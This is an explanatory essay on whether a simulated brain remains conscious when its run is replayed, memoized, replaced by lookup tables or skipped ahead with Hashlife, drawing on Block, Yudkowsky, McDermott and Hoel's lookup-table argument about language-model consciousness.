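# Replaying a Simulated Brain: Does Consciousness Have a Sharp Boundary under Memoization, Skipped States and Distribution?

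## What the thought experiment assumes and what "no sharp boundary" could mean

Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have used an imagined simulation of a human brain to test whether consciousness has a sharp boundary. In the usual version, a computer simulates the brain and its surroundings together, with nothing entering or leaving the simulated world. The simulated person walks about, sees things and perhaps hurts a finger. After one complete run, the operators repeat the simulation with alterations. They load states saved from the first run, look up results instead of computing them, skip some states, or spread the work across distant machines. Each alteration can be tiny, and every state that still appears matches the first run. If the person in the first run was conscious, it is hard to identify which alteration ended the experience.

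"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness. A system has it if, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be that system. Someone with a crushed finger pulls the hand away and complains, but also feels pain, and the puzzle is about that feeling. The behaviour is the same in every version that keeps all the states, so we cannot use the simulated person's reports to find the boundary.

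### The simulated brain

A simulation of this kind needs a state, which is the full set of values at one step, and a fixed update rule, which computes the next state from the current one. If s(t) is the state at step t and F is the rule, then s(t+1) = F(s(t)), so applying F repeatedly to the starting state s(0) produces the whole run.

The forum essay *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* uses a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its neighbours. In the best-known example, Conway's Game of Life, the grid is flat and each cell is either live or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The Game of Life can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. As the computer scientist's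 blog essay *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* points out, this means that if a computer can simulate a mind, some arrangement of live and dead cells can too.

The grid in the forum essay is three-dimensional and large enough to hold the person and their surroundings in as much physical detail as the case requires. The machine might update the grid 10,000 times a second and still run far slower than real time. The simulated person would not notice, because every clock in the simulated world would slow down equally. Salom (2020) presents a physicist's version of the puzzle in *The hard problem and the measurement problem* and likewise concludes that a closed simulation containing conscious people could run as slowly as one likes.

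The simulation is also deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and inputs always give the same sequence of states. The thought experiment excludes communication with the outside so that the simulation has no inputs and its starting state alone determines everything that follows. If the simulated person could talk to the operators, a recording would match only the conversation that took place. Chance events in the brain pose little difficulty, because the programmers can generate a list of random numbers in advance and include it in the starting state.

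One might worry that sealing a mind off from the world would itself put an end to experience. Salom imagines artificial agents who at first have real bodies and real sensors, with a computer controlling them from a distance. At some moment the operators replace the sensor readings with computed ones that closely match. Nothing in the processing changes at the switch, so it is hard to see why experience should stop there. (This is already an argument from a change that seems harmless, and a reader who distrusts such arguments may distrust it too.)

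The thought experiment also assumes that a digital description can capture a brain. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson treats it as an open question whether an animal brain has a "clean digital abstraction layer". By this he means a description that an observer could extract without destroying the brain, and that would predict its behaviour very well apart from ordinary random noise. If brains have no such layer, nobody could copy a particular living person into the machine. The thought experiment would still work, because it needs only some conscious simulated brain, which need not be a copy of anyone's. But it would fail if consciousness itself depended on physical detail that a digital description leaves out.

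### Why a functionalist accepts the first run

Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, regardless of what performs it. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, trace it to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam noticed that the same abstract machine can run on different hardware and that the same psychological state, such as pain, can occur in different kinds of organism. He argued that the best explanation of both facts is that psychological states are computational states. Bishop and Nasuto reject the view, and Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, describe it as popular among computer scientists but not universally accepted. The thought experiment assumes functionalism, so someone who rejects it need not accept that even the first run of the simulation is conscious.

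A functionalist has a good reason not to stop there, because the machine really does perform the computation. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, give a strict definition of what it means to perform, or implement, a computation. The machine's physical states must correspond to the computation's states and change as the computation prescribes. This must hold for every input and disturbance for which the computation is defined, not only for those in the run that occurred.

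The ordinary run passes this test. If a technician flips a single cell halfway through, the machine applies the update rule to the altered grid and produces the future the altered brain would have had. A system's counterfactual structure is what it would have done if its state or input had been different, and the ordinary run has all of it.

Kanai and Ma require more than the bare definition of implementation before they grant consciousness. The states must also be real causal divisions within the machine, not groupings chosen by an observer, and the machine must reproduce the internal organisation on which consciousness depends. They do not claim that every simulation of a brain would qualify. So a functionalist who accepts that the first run on ordinary hardware is conscious is assuming more than that definition requires.

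Salom reaches the same conclusion from behaviour. He argues that if two agents react, report their feelings and puzzle over their own experience in the same way, then either both are conscious or neither is. This claim is stronger than a functionalist needs, and probably stronger than most would want. A machine that looked up each response in an enormous list would also behave the same way, and many functionalists deny that it would be conscious.

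### Reruns, replays and lookup tables

After the first run, the operators can produce the same states again in different ways, and confusing them undermines much of the argument. In a rerun, the computer starts from the same state and computes everything again. In a replay, it loads the recorded states in order without computing any of them from the one before. A lookup table is a stored list that gives an output for every input in its range, including inputs that never occur. Here the input can be a whole state and the output the state that follows it.

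If nobody interferes, all three take the computer's memory through the same sequence. They come apart when the technician flips a cell.

| | Where the next state comes from | Effect of flipping one cell | What the operators must store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The update rule, applied to the present state | Later states change as the rule dictates | The starting state and the rule |
| Replay | The next item in the recording | The next recorded state overwrites the change | One state for each step of the run |
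| Lookup table | The entry listed under the present state | The computer reads a different entry, and later states change as the rule dictates | One entry for every possible state |

A rerun raises the least doubt. Salom argues that identical activity from an identical start must bring the same experience each time, since having happened before changes nothing in the machine. A replay is more doubtful because it lacks counterfactual structure, and by Kanai and Ma's definition it does not implement the computation. A complete lookup table gives the right output for every possible input but may have none of the brain's inner workings. Kanai and Ma once proposed identifying a system's states purely by the outputs that would follow from every possible series of inputs. They now regard that proposal as incomplete, partly because it makes a full lookup table equivalent to the system it copies.

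A complete table is also far larger than a recording. A recording of a million steps has about a million entries. A grid of 300 two-valued cells has 2^300 possible states, roughly 2 followed by 90 zeros, and a complete table needs an entry for each. Aaronson similarly argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that a table of replies to every possible conversation up to some fixed length would be finite but far too large for the observable universe. Small tables, however, are common. The next value of a cell in the Game of Life depends on nine cells, so a list of 512 entries can replace the update rule, and few people would say that a computer using such a list had stopped computing. Looking up a value can therefore be part of computing, and whether it counts as such depends a good deal on how much each entry covers.

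### The sorites argument

A man with 100,000 hairs on his head is not bald. Taking one hair from a man who is not bald never makes him bald. If we apply this 100,000 times, it follows that a man with no hair is not bald. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap, because an old version removes grains of sand from a heap one at a time.

The general form is simple. Number the cases from 0 to N, and let C(k) mean that case k has the property in question. The argument has two premises:

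1. C(0) is true.
2. For every k below N, if C(k) is true then C(k+1) is true.

Applying the second premise N times gives C(N). In the simulation, C(0) is the claim that the person in the ordinary run is conscious, and C(N) might be the claim that a recording that nobody ever plays is conscious.

The argument also works in reverse. Someone can start from the premise that the recording is not conscious, add that no tiny change could create consciousness, and conclude that the first run was not conscious either. The argument's form gives no reason to prefer either direction, so the choice depends on which end of the series one is surer about.

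Most people would rather keep the claims about both ends of the series and reject the second premise, that C(k) always carries over to C(k+1). In standard logic, rejecting it implies that for some k, C(k) is true and C(k+1) is false. For baldness, that means there is an exact number of hairs at which losing one more makes a man bald. This sounds absurd, and people who say there is "no sharp boundary" are usually reacting to that absurdity, but they can mean at least three different things.

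People who say there is no sharp boundary may mean that baldness comes in degrees. A man with 5,000 hairs is balder than a man with 50,000, and each lost hair makes him slightly balder. If the truth of "he is not bald" falls evenly from 1 to 0 as he loses 100,000 hairs, each lost hair lowers it by one hundred-thousandth. Each step of the argument is then almost entirely true, but the argument fails because the small losses add up. In the simulation, experience would likewise grow fainter or poorer along the series. There is still an exact line between one hair and none, and between the faintest experience and no experience, but degrees can make that last step matter very little.

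Or they may mean that some cases are indeterminate. A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even if we count his hairs, because neither the facts nor the meaning of "bald" settles the question. In an indeterminate case of the simulation, no fact would settle whether the system is conscious. This differs from faint experience, because a faint pain is still definitely a pain.

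Another view, called epistemicism, is that there is an exact boundary which nobody can locate. Its best-known defender is the philosopher Timothy Williamson. On this view, one particular hair makes the difference between being bald and not being bald, and our use of the word "bald" determines which hair in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. For the simulation, this would mean that experience stops at one definite alteration, although no test or amount of reflection could reveal which.

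Gradualism here covers two views, that consciousness comes in degrees and that its boundary is indeterminate. It excludes the view that the boundary is sharp but hidden. All three views predict that people will search for a sharp boundary and fail to find it, so that failure alone doesn't support gradualism over a hidden boundary.

Baldness is also an easier case than consciousness. We all know that baldness depends on how much hair a man has and where it grows, and once we know those facts, there is nothing more to discover about whether he is bald. There is no agreement on what quantity consciousness depends on, and philosophers dispute whether a system could be a borderline case of feeling anything at all.

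### Where the thought experiment comes from

The ideas in this argument appeared separately before they were combined. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by searching a stored list of sensible replies. The same year, Arnold Zuboff published "The Story of a Brain", in which scientists divide a brain and scatter its parts while trying to preserve its owner's experience. The roboticist Hans Moravec discussed simulated minds in *Mind Children* (1988), and the philosopher Tim Maudlin wrote about computation and inactive machinery in 1989. Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) centers on simulated people whose states a computer produces out of order.

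Computer scientists continued to discuss the puzzle. *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?* draws on both Moravec and Egan and names the sorites paradox. An AI researcher's blog post, *HashLife and Permutation City* (2016), returns to Egan's novel. Aaronson's talk describes people simulating neurons by passing slips of paper, and raises the question of whether a lookup table needs to be read. Popular Science's *Is A Simulated Brain Conscious?* describes the table to a general audience as an impossibly long notebook. Salom's computer is a wooden device that marks symbols in sand.

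Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) moved the replay into a living brain. In their thought experiment, scientists record the firing of every neuron and then play it back into the same neurons. A later preprint, *The Neural Replay Thought Experiment*, varies the physical form of the recorded pattern. Forum writers have also written their own versions, including *The conscious tape* and *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness*, whose author reports having no background in philosophy of mind and still being confused about which scenarios involve a conscious mind.

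## Replaying and caching a simulated brain step by step

A network of three units is small enough to write out in full, and the operators can rerun it, replay it or look up its results just as they would with a simulated brain. Call the units a, b and c. Each holds either 0 or 1, and at every step all three change together by this rule:

- a' = b XOR c
- b' = a
- c' = b

The mark ' stands for the value at the next step. XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Units b and c each just copy a neighbour, so only unit a seems to calculate anything.

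We can write a state as three digits, so that 100 means that a is 1 and the others are 0. From 100, unit a becomes 0 because b and c are both 0, unit b copies the 1 from a, and unit c copies the 0 from b. The next state is 010. If the computer keeps applying the rule, the network passes through seven states and returns to its start:

100 → 010 → 101 → 110 → 111 → 011 → 001 → 100

The one remaining state, 000, leads only to itself. Few people think that three units feel anything, but in a system this small we can see exactly what each way of repeating a run preserves and omits.

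A rerun applies the rule again from 100, and a replay copies the seven stored states into memory in order. The computer can also use lookup tables. Unit a depends on two other units, so its table has four rows:

| b | c | Next value of a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A table for the whole network has eight rows, one for each possible state:

| Present state | Next state |
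|---|---|
| 100 | 010 |
| 010 | 101 |
| 101 | 110 |
| 110 | 111 |
| 111 | 011 |
| 011 | 001 |
| 001 | 100 |
| 000 | 000 |

Suppose a technician flips unit b while the network is in state 100, which turns the state into 110. In a rerun, the next state is 111, as the rule requires, and the network then stays three states ahead of where it would have been. In a replay, the next state is still 010, so the change is lost. The eight-row table gives 111, as the rerun does.

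Programmers usually let a memoized calculation fill in its table as it runs. The computer applies the rule the first time it meets an input, then stores the result for reuse. After one run of the small network, the table holds seven of the eight possible rows. If the technician flips b in state 100, the computer finds 110 in the table and correctly moves to 111. If the technician flips a instead, the state becomes 000, which is not in the table, so the computer applies the rule.

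The memoized network therefore reacts to every disturbance as the rerun does, even though it never uses the rule in an undisturbed second run. Its store holds the same seven states as the recording, but the network finds the next state by checking the present one, whereas a replay counts steps.

### From torture to playback

The LessWrong post *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation* turns the replay into a moral problem. In case A, some people seize a man called John Smith, scan his brain, torture him, and then restore him so completely that it is as though the torture never happened. In case B they scan his brain and run a detailed simulation of it undergoing ten seconds of torture, over and over. In case C they save every timestep of that simulation to disk, then load the timesteps into memory one after another, each overwriting the last. (Two further cases encrypt the saved states, which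 raises a separate question about records that nobody can read.)

The post takes case A to be certainly wrong and finds no moral reason to treat a supercomputer differently from neurons, so it concludes that case B is just as wrong. Case C has the same sequence of brain states and the same outputs as case B, but it consists of copying files from a disk, and it is hard to believe that anyone could torture a man that way.

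The post uses torture to show that the puzzle is about more than words. Two people might agree on every fact about case C and still disagree about whether to call it "experience", but whether someone is in agony doesn't depend on what we call it. One commenter restates the puzzle by asking whether, if you were John Smith and knew how far along the series your enemies would go, you would expect to suffer more in some cases than in others. We can easily value a system gradually less as it becomes less like a brain, but it is much harder to say what it would mean for the system to count gradually less towards what you should expect to feel.

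The recording in case C would be large but not absurdly so. According to the post, a brain has about 120 trillion synapses. If each needs one byte per timestep, a single state takes up 120 terabytes. Ten seconds of simulation with a timestep every millisecond would produce 10,000 states, which would take up 1.2 exabytes, or 1.2 million terabytes. One byte per synapse is only a guess at how much detail matters, and a simulation that tracked the brain's chemistry would need far more.

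Several commenters reply that all the harm occurs in case B, because the torturers had to run the simulation to make the recording, and loading it back adds no more. Corbin (2001), in *Can Pure Lookup Tables Be Conscious?*, had already described a thought experiment that makes this reply attractive. He imagined a giant Game of Life board made of electric lights, with circuits underneath that compute each new pattern from the last. He assumed that a person simulated on this board would be as conscious as we are. Then he replaced the circuits with a mechanical arm that lays a series of prepared sheets on the board, each with bright spots of fluorescent paint in the right places. An onlooker would see the same patterns, but Corbin thought it obvious that the sheets felt nothing, just as a television re-creation of torture hurts nobody.

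Though persuasive, the picture changes two things. The arm stops computing the patterns, and it replaces a working circuit board with painted sheets. Case C makes only the first change. The same memory chips hold the same values, and the electrical activity in them is just as real. Agreeing with Corbin about the sheets therefore doesn't settle whether the same verdict applies to Case C.

In the discussion of the post, one participant proposed mixing cases B and C, so that at every step the machine randomly either computes the next state or reads the saved copy. In the small network, when the state is 100, a coin toss would decide whether the computer applies the rule to get 010 or copies 010 from the disk. Someone who saw only the states could not tell which had happened, because the result is the same. The participant concluded that there is no clear boundary between computing and reading,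 and that it would be odd to treat them as morally different.

That conclusion goes too far, because the machine could keep a log of its coin tosses. There is a definite fact about what it did at each step, even if we can't tell from the brain states. If only computed steps carry experience, then chance determines how much suffering occurs each time the machine runs. The mixture does show that many cases lie between B and C, and that the operators can move from one to the other as gradually as they like.

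### One hundred thousand conversions

*Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* uses a rate of 10,000 steps a second, so a ten-second run has 100,000 steps. In case 0, the computer calculates every step. In case 1, it loads the first state from the recording and calculates the other 99,999. In case 2, it loads the first two, and so on up to case 100,000, which is a complete replay. (From here on, these numbers replace the post's letters.) Each case differs from the one before in a single step, which lasts a ten-thousandth of a second and leaves the same values in memory whether the state is calculated or loaded.

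The order in which the operators convert the steps matters. If they work forward from the start, case 50,000 consists of five seconds of playback followed by five seconds of unbroken computation. Someone who thinks playback produces no experience can say the person's pain begins five seconds late.

The operators could instead convert every other step. The computer loads state 1, computes state 2 from it, loads state 3 from the disk, computes state 4 from that, and so on. It again loads 50,000 states and computes 50,000, but it never computes a state from one it has computed. If a technician flips a unit, the change affects at most one later state before the next load overwrites it.

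These two runs contain the same brain states and the same number of computed steps, but in one the causal chain continues unbroken for five seconds, and in the other it never lasts longer than a single step. Someone who thinks experience fades in proportion to the number of loaded steps must assign both runs the same amount of experience, while someone who thinks unbroken causation matters will rate them very differently. So even the halfway point of the series has no single description, and any view about where experience disappears must first specify whether it depends on the number of loaded steps, the length of unbroken causation, or some other quantity.

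### Caching by neuron, region and whole brain

The operators can also replace the simulated brain with lookup tables part by part. One commenter on *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation* describes a range of table sizes. At one extreme, a single table takes John Smith's starting state and a length of time and gives the result. The operators could instead use a table for each major region of his brain and combine the results at short intervals, or use tables for groups of neurons or single neurons. At the other extreme, a table with four rows replaces a single logic gate, and the machine would have to consult it an enormous number of times. The commenter asks what would happen if every neuron in your brain became a lookup table, and whether you would notice.

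Giving each neuron its own four-row table seems harmless, because each lookup still depends on what the neighbouring neurons are doing, and activity still spreads from neuron to neuron along the brain's connections. When the operators merge two neurons into one table, the signal between them no longer occurs as a separate event, because the joint table already contains its effect. When they merge whole regions, only the signals between regions remain. After the last merger, the machine performs a single lookup at each step, and no part of the brain acts on any other part except through that one table.

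The commenter guesses that a simulation made of neuron-sized lookups has some experience every time it runs. For tables the size of a brain or a large region, the commenter thinks any experience would occur once, when someone works out the table, and later lookups would add none. This is reasonable, but the commenter doesn't specify at what size between a neuron and a region the change happens, and the operators can merge the tables one neuron at a time.

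Table size limits how much of a network a single table can replace. In the three-unit network, the separate tables have four, two and two rows, and the single table for the whole network also has eight. The totals match only because the network is so small. For 300 units with two inputs each, separate tables need 1,200 rows in total, while a single merged table needs 2^300. A table for a region of 20 units that receives signals from five units outside it needs 2^25 rows, about 34 million, and adding another unit usually doubles that number.

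A complete table may be too large to build even for one realistic neuron. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs and each can be on or off, there are 2^1000 possible patterns, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. The operators could instead make tables for smaller pieces of the neuron, but they could not build up from those to a table for the entire cell.

Memoization avoids the problem because the computer stores only the patterns that come up. In a run of 100,000 steps, each neuron can receive at most 100,000 different input patterns, and the whole brain passes through at most 100,000 states. When the operators restart the simulation from the same state, every lookup succeeds. They can therefore go from cached neurons to a cached brain without making a complete table.

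A fully memoized brain is close to a replay, but each step still depends on its present state. Hal Finney, whose argument Corbin quotes, thought this put a lookup table on a par with the original brain. He argued that the index used to pick out an entry carries as much information as the brain state, and that its changes are just as causal. Corbin admitted that the changes were causal but hoped to refute Finney's claim later. His argument about the painted sheets covers only a recording of a single run, and he left open whether a complete table could be conscious.

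The memoized brain also keeps the update rule to use on states it has not stored. Kanai and Ma would not count this in its favor, because they require the parts that would handle other possibilities to contribute to the actual run, and the rule goes unused. Whether a possibility that never arises can affect experience is a separate dispute.

### The argument and four ways to answer it

For the series of 100,000 conversions, let C(k) mean that the simulated person feels pain at some point during case k. The argument then runs:

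1. C(0) is true: the person feels pain when the computer works out every step.
2. For every k from 0 to 99,999, if C(k) is true then C(k+1) is true: converting one more step never removes the pain.
3. Therefore C(100,000) is true: the person feels pain in a complete replay.

A functionalist who thinks the first run was conscious will accept the first premise, because case 0 is an ordinary rerun. The case for the second premise is that each conversion changes very little. It affects a ten-thousandth of a second and leaves every value in memory the same. The person's reports also stay the same, but they would even if some pain were lost.

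Corbin warns against a bad argument of the same form. It says that one atom is not intelligent, and that adding a single atom to an unintelligent collection cannot make it intelligent, so no collection of atoms is intelligent. The conclusion is false because human brains are intelligent collections of atoms. Corbin invites his readers to look for the same mistake in his own reasoning. The example shows that a small change can matter even when it seems obvious that it couldn't, but the premise about conversions may still be true.

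The words "at some point" also matter. If C(k) meant that the pain lasts for the full ten seconds, someone who thinks that playback produces no experience could reject the second premise at the first conversion, because the pain would start a ten-thousandth of a second late. With the weaker wording, they can reject it only when the computed stretch at the end becomes too short to contain any pain. The shortest stretch that can contain pain is surely longer than a single step and no longer than a second, but its exact length is unclear, so even this apparently clear-cut view has a vague boundary.

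The four answers to the thought experiment differ in which of the three claims they accept:

| Answer | Is case 0 conscious? | Does every conversion preserve consciousness? | Is the full replay conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness fades or becomes indeterminate | Yes | Not quite: small losses add up, or some cases have no definite answer | No |
| Consciousness stops where live causation stops | Yes | No | No |
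| Consciousness is never lost | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The simulation never had it | No | Yes, but only because there was nothing to lose | No |

The last row relies on standard logic, in which "if C(k) then C(k+1)" counts as true whenever C(k) is false. People who deny that any simulation is conscious can therefore agree that no conversion removes the pain, and avoid the conclusion by rejecting the opening premise. They have the least to explain about the middle of the series, but they must explain what the working brain simulation at the start lacks.

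People who think experience depends on live causation have a principled reason to reject the second premise, because computing a step from the previous one differs from copying it from a disk. People usually have no such reason in the case of baldness. Those who hold the causal view still have to explain how it applies to runs that mix computed and copied steps, and how much live causation an experience needs.

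### Block's machine and the size of its table

The argument would matter less if nobody could reach the far end of the series even in principle. Most published doubts about whether a mind could be a lookup table concern tables that cover everything that might happen. The best known belongs to the machine Block describes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*.

Block argued against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagined a large team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, a machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the person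 answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine could keep up its end of the conversation for the whole hour, but Block thought that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence we see in its replies belongs to the programmers.

Block concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes.

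Block's machine differs from a replayed brain because its table connects sentences with sentences, and nothing in it corresponds to the state of Aunt Bertha's brain. A replay of a simulated brain goes through every state of that brain. We might therefore be certain that Block's machine feels nothing and still be unsure about the replay. Block was also writing about intelligence, by which he meant something like thought or reason, and a system might conceivably have intelligence without experience, or the reverse.

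Block's table would be enormous. One objection he considers starts from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GAZP vs. GLUT* gives a smaller example, limited to the 850 words of Basic English and conversations of twenty remarks with ten words each. With 850 choices for each of the 200 words, there are 850^200, or about 7.6 × 10^585, possible conversations.

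McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, limits each remark to 85 words, mostly from a list of 10,000 common ones, to reduce the size of the table. He still finds about 10^367 possible remarks at each turn, so a conversation of fifty exchanges would need a table with at least 10^17,000 entries. For comparison, he estimates the volume of the observable universe at about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, the smallest units of volume that physicists ordinarily discuss.

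The number of entries is finite only because the conversation has a time limit. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) uses arithmetic to make this point. There are infinitely many possible sums, so no finite rulebook can list all the answers, and at least the part that handles sums must calculate. Block replies to such worries that people don't live forever either, and that nobody could pass a conversation test lasting five hundred years. A machine with a long enough table could keep up a conversation for any human lifetime. The simulated brain also runs for a fixed time, so the argument about arithmetic doesn't apply to it.

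### Where the table came from

Yudkowsky is more interested in how anyone could have obtained the giant lookup table (GLUT) than in its size, because a table that gives the same responses as a human brain is extraordinarily improbable and needs an explanation. His "generalized anti-zombie principle" (GAZP) says roughly that if we trace talk about consciousness back to its source, we will generally find something conscious. The obvious way to make the table is to take a full description of a brain and compute its response to every possible series of inputs. He argues that those computations would create an unimaginable number of conscious people, many of them in pain. He compares the finished table to a mobile phone, which can produce talk about consciousness because a person is speaking at the other end of the line.

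Block makes a similar comparison with a two-way radio, but he notes that the person at the other end of a radio hears your question before answering it, whereas the machine's programmers finished their work before the conversation began.

Yudkowsky also considers a table that someone picks at random from a vast bin of possible tables. If a selection process finds the table that matches a human brain, he thinks the process is probably conscious. If the match is pure luck, he thinks the table would not be conscious.

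His argument explains why the table's remarks make sense. It doesn't settle whether looking up an entry involves any experience, because someone who thinks it does could accept everything he says about the table's history. With a replay, we already know the history. The recording looks like the activity of a mind because the computer ran a mind to make it, and some commenters on the John Smith post use the anti-zombie principle to place all of the torture in that first run. They may be right, but a principle about where consciousness came from doesn't settle whether it occurs again during the replay.

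McDermott defends the table's intelligence by appealing to how it could have been made. Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. Programmers often use automatic steps to make a program faster while preserving what it does, and such steps could in principle turn the model into Block's table without a team of writers. McDermott argues that we should grant the optimised program whatever mental states we were willing to grant the original. This is very close to the premise that no conversion removes the pain, but he deliberately leaves out phenomenal consciousness, so his conclusion is about thoughts and beliefs.

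McDermott also gives a gradual argument for the opposite conclusion. He begins with an actor who answers questions as Aunt Bertha, then imagines 10^367 tiny actors, each of whom records a reply to one of the remarks the questioner might make next. The actors then prepare two remarks ahead, then three, until they have recorded the entire table before the conversation starts. At the beginning the questioner is plainly talking to an actor. McDermott sees no believable point at which the delay between recording a reply and playing it becomes long enough to change this, so he concludes that the finished table is only a channel for the actors' minds.

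A table that came from a program and one that came from actors could match entry for entry, and the machines using them would behave identically. Yet McDermott's two arguments together imply that the first machine may have a mind, while the second merely passes on other people's thoughts. This is acceptable if a system's history can determine whether it has a mind. Anyone who thinks that only its present workings count must reject one of the arguments, even though the steps in both seem equally harmless.

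### Hoel's substitution and the reply to it

Lookup tables have since become part of a debate about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, starts from how scientists test a theory of consciousness. They use the theory to predict what a system experiences from its inner workings, then compare this prediction with what they infer from the system's behaviour, such as a spoken report or a button press.

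Hoel then imagines replacing the system with another that gives the same output for every input but works differently inside. The scientists' inference stays the same because the behaviour does. If the theory's prediction changes, it no longer matches the inference, and Hoel counts the theory as refuted. If the prediction never changes, however different the replacement, it depends on behaviour alone. Behaviour could never contradict such a theory, and Hoel calls it trivial.

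Hoel's clearest example of a replacement is a lookup table. It has no changing inner states and no flow of information between parts, so a theory could call it conscious only on the basis of its outputs, which would make the theory trivial. Hoel assumes that trivial theories are false and concludes that the table is not conscious.

Hoel connects the table to a language model through a neural network in which signals pass through a single layer of units between input and output. A wide enough network of this kind can approximate the model's behaviour as closely as we like, and a table can reproduce the network's behaviour exactly. A theory on which the language model is conscious but the table is not must rely on some property that is lost in one of these replacements. But the behaviour stays the same throughout, so by his earlier reasoning any such theory is refuted. He concludes that a language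 model that no longer learns once it is in use is not conscious. He thinks the argument may not apply to humans, because our brains change with each experience and a fixed table cannot replace a system that continually learns.

In June 2026 the blogger julianrdcosta replied, in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, that nobody could make the substitution for a system as large as a language model. It is easy for multiplying single digits, where a memory chip with 100 cells can store all the products, a small circuit can calculate them, and both would fit inside a pocket calculator. Pythia-12b, a fairly small language model, takes up about 40 gigabytes, but the blogger calculates that a table of its output for every possible input would take up 1.8 × 10^9641 bytes. Data centres on every planet in the galaxy could store only a minute fraction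 of that. Scientists infer consciousness from observed behaviour, and a table that cannot exist has none, so there is nothing to compare the theory's prediction with.

Hoel answered in the comments that his argument doesn't require anyone to build the table. He wrote that if physicists could describe a machine that would refute general relativity, they wouldn't ignore it just because it was too big to build. He added that the table is only the simplest example, and that other replacements, such as the single-layer network, would serve the same purpose.

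Hoel is right that a replacement need not be practical to expose a flaw in a theory, but this reply weakens part of his case. One of the 2025 paper's several reasons why the argument applies more strongly to language models than to people is that a language model's replacements are "literally constructible via known methods". If a table that could never exist is good enough for a language model, it is hard to object that the corresponding table for a human brain might not be constructible. The single-layer network doesn't obviously help either, because the version Hoel matches directly with a table has one unit for every possible input and would be just as impossible to build. His claim that humans differ must then depend mostly on continual learning.

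Hoel's later paper, *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026), again uses the lookup table as a fixed reference point, treating even an astronomically large one as a system with the least possible potential for consciousness. Someone might object that the stored entries themselves could be conscious. Hoel replies that a book could then be conscious too.

Neither paper deals directly with a replayed brain. Hoel's tables link inputs to outputs, as Block's does, but the sealed simulation has no inputs or outputs. A table of its whole states, like the eight-row table for the small network, also includes anything the simulated person learns, because synaptic strengths are part of each state.

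### Impossible tables and possible recordings

Whether it matters that a table could not physically exist depends on what someone is using it to prove. Block wanted to refute the claim that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly. If that were true, nothing in any possible universe could have that capacity and lack intelligence. One coherent description of an exception is enough to refute the claim, so Block says he needs only a logically possible machine. He adds, more playfully, that physics might allow matter to be infinitely divisible, and then the tapes could fit inside a human head.

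Block's machine will never exist, so it isn't a counterexample to the more modest claim that anything in the actual world that can talk sensibly for an hour has a mind. McDermott reports that the philosophers Copeland and Proudfoot defend Alan Turing's conversation test on these grounds. The blogger who replied to Hoel also relies on the limits of storage, arguing that any system we meet that talks as well as a language model must have some complicated internal structure, because a lookup table that talked that well wouldn't fit in the galaxy.

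Computational functionalism is meant to hold for any system that performs the right computation, however strange, so its defenders cannot dismiss a case merely because it would be too large to build. But they can reasonably say that our intuitions about such a case deserve little trust. Nobody can picture a table with 10^585 entries, and people who feel sure that it would have no mind may be picturing something far smaller, like a telephone directory.

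The recording has none of these difficulties. At 120 terabytes per state, 100,000 states take up 12 exabytes, whereas the number of entries in a complete table for the same brain would have nearly 290 trillion digits. The operators need only the 100,000 entries that the first run used. If they can run the simulation, they can also replay it, given enough disks, even slow ones. Anyone who denies that the complete replay is conscious must therefore reject one of the argument's two premises, and cannot avoid doing so by objecting that the universe is too small to hold the recording.

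## Skipping states and splitting the work across machines

A complete replay passes through every state of the simulated brain, but the operators can also skip states. A method for the Game of Life, now called Hashlife, already does this. Gosper (1984) described it in *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces* and noted that the idea extends to grids with more dimensions and more values per cell, so in principle it would also work on the three-dimensional grid that holds the simulated brain.

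### How Hashlife jumps ahead

In the Game of Life, a change can spread by at most one cell per step, because each cell depends only on itself and its eight neighbours. Suppose we know every cell in a square but nothing about the cells outside it. After one step we can't be sure of the outermost ring of cells, after two steps we can't be sure of the next ring in, and so on, so the middle stays predictable for longest.

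Hashlife uses squares whose sides are powers of two. From a square of side 2^k, the computer computes the state of the central square of side 2^(k-1) after 2^(k-2) steps.

When k = 3, the square has 8 cells on each side, and the computer works out its central 4×4 square two steps later. It first applies the rule of the game to the middle of each of nine overlapping 4×4 squares. This gives nine 2×2 squares, which fit together into a 6×6 square one step later. The computer then divides the 6×6 square into four overlapping 4×4 squares and repeats the process. The four new 2×2 squares form the central 4×4 square at the second step.

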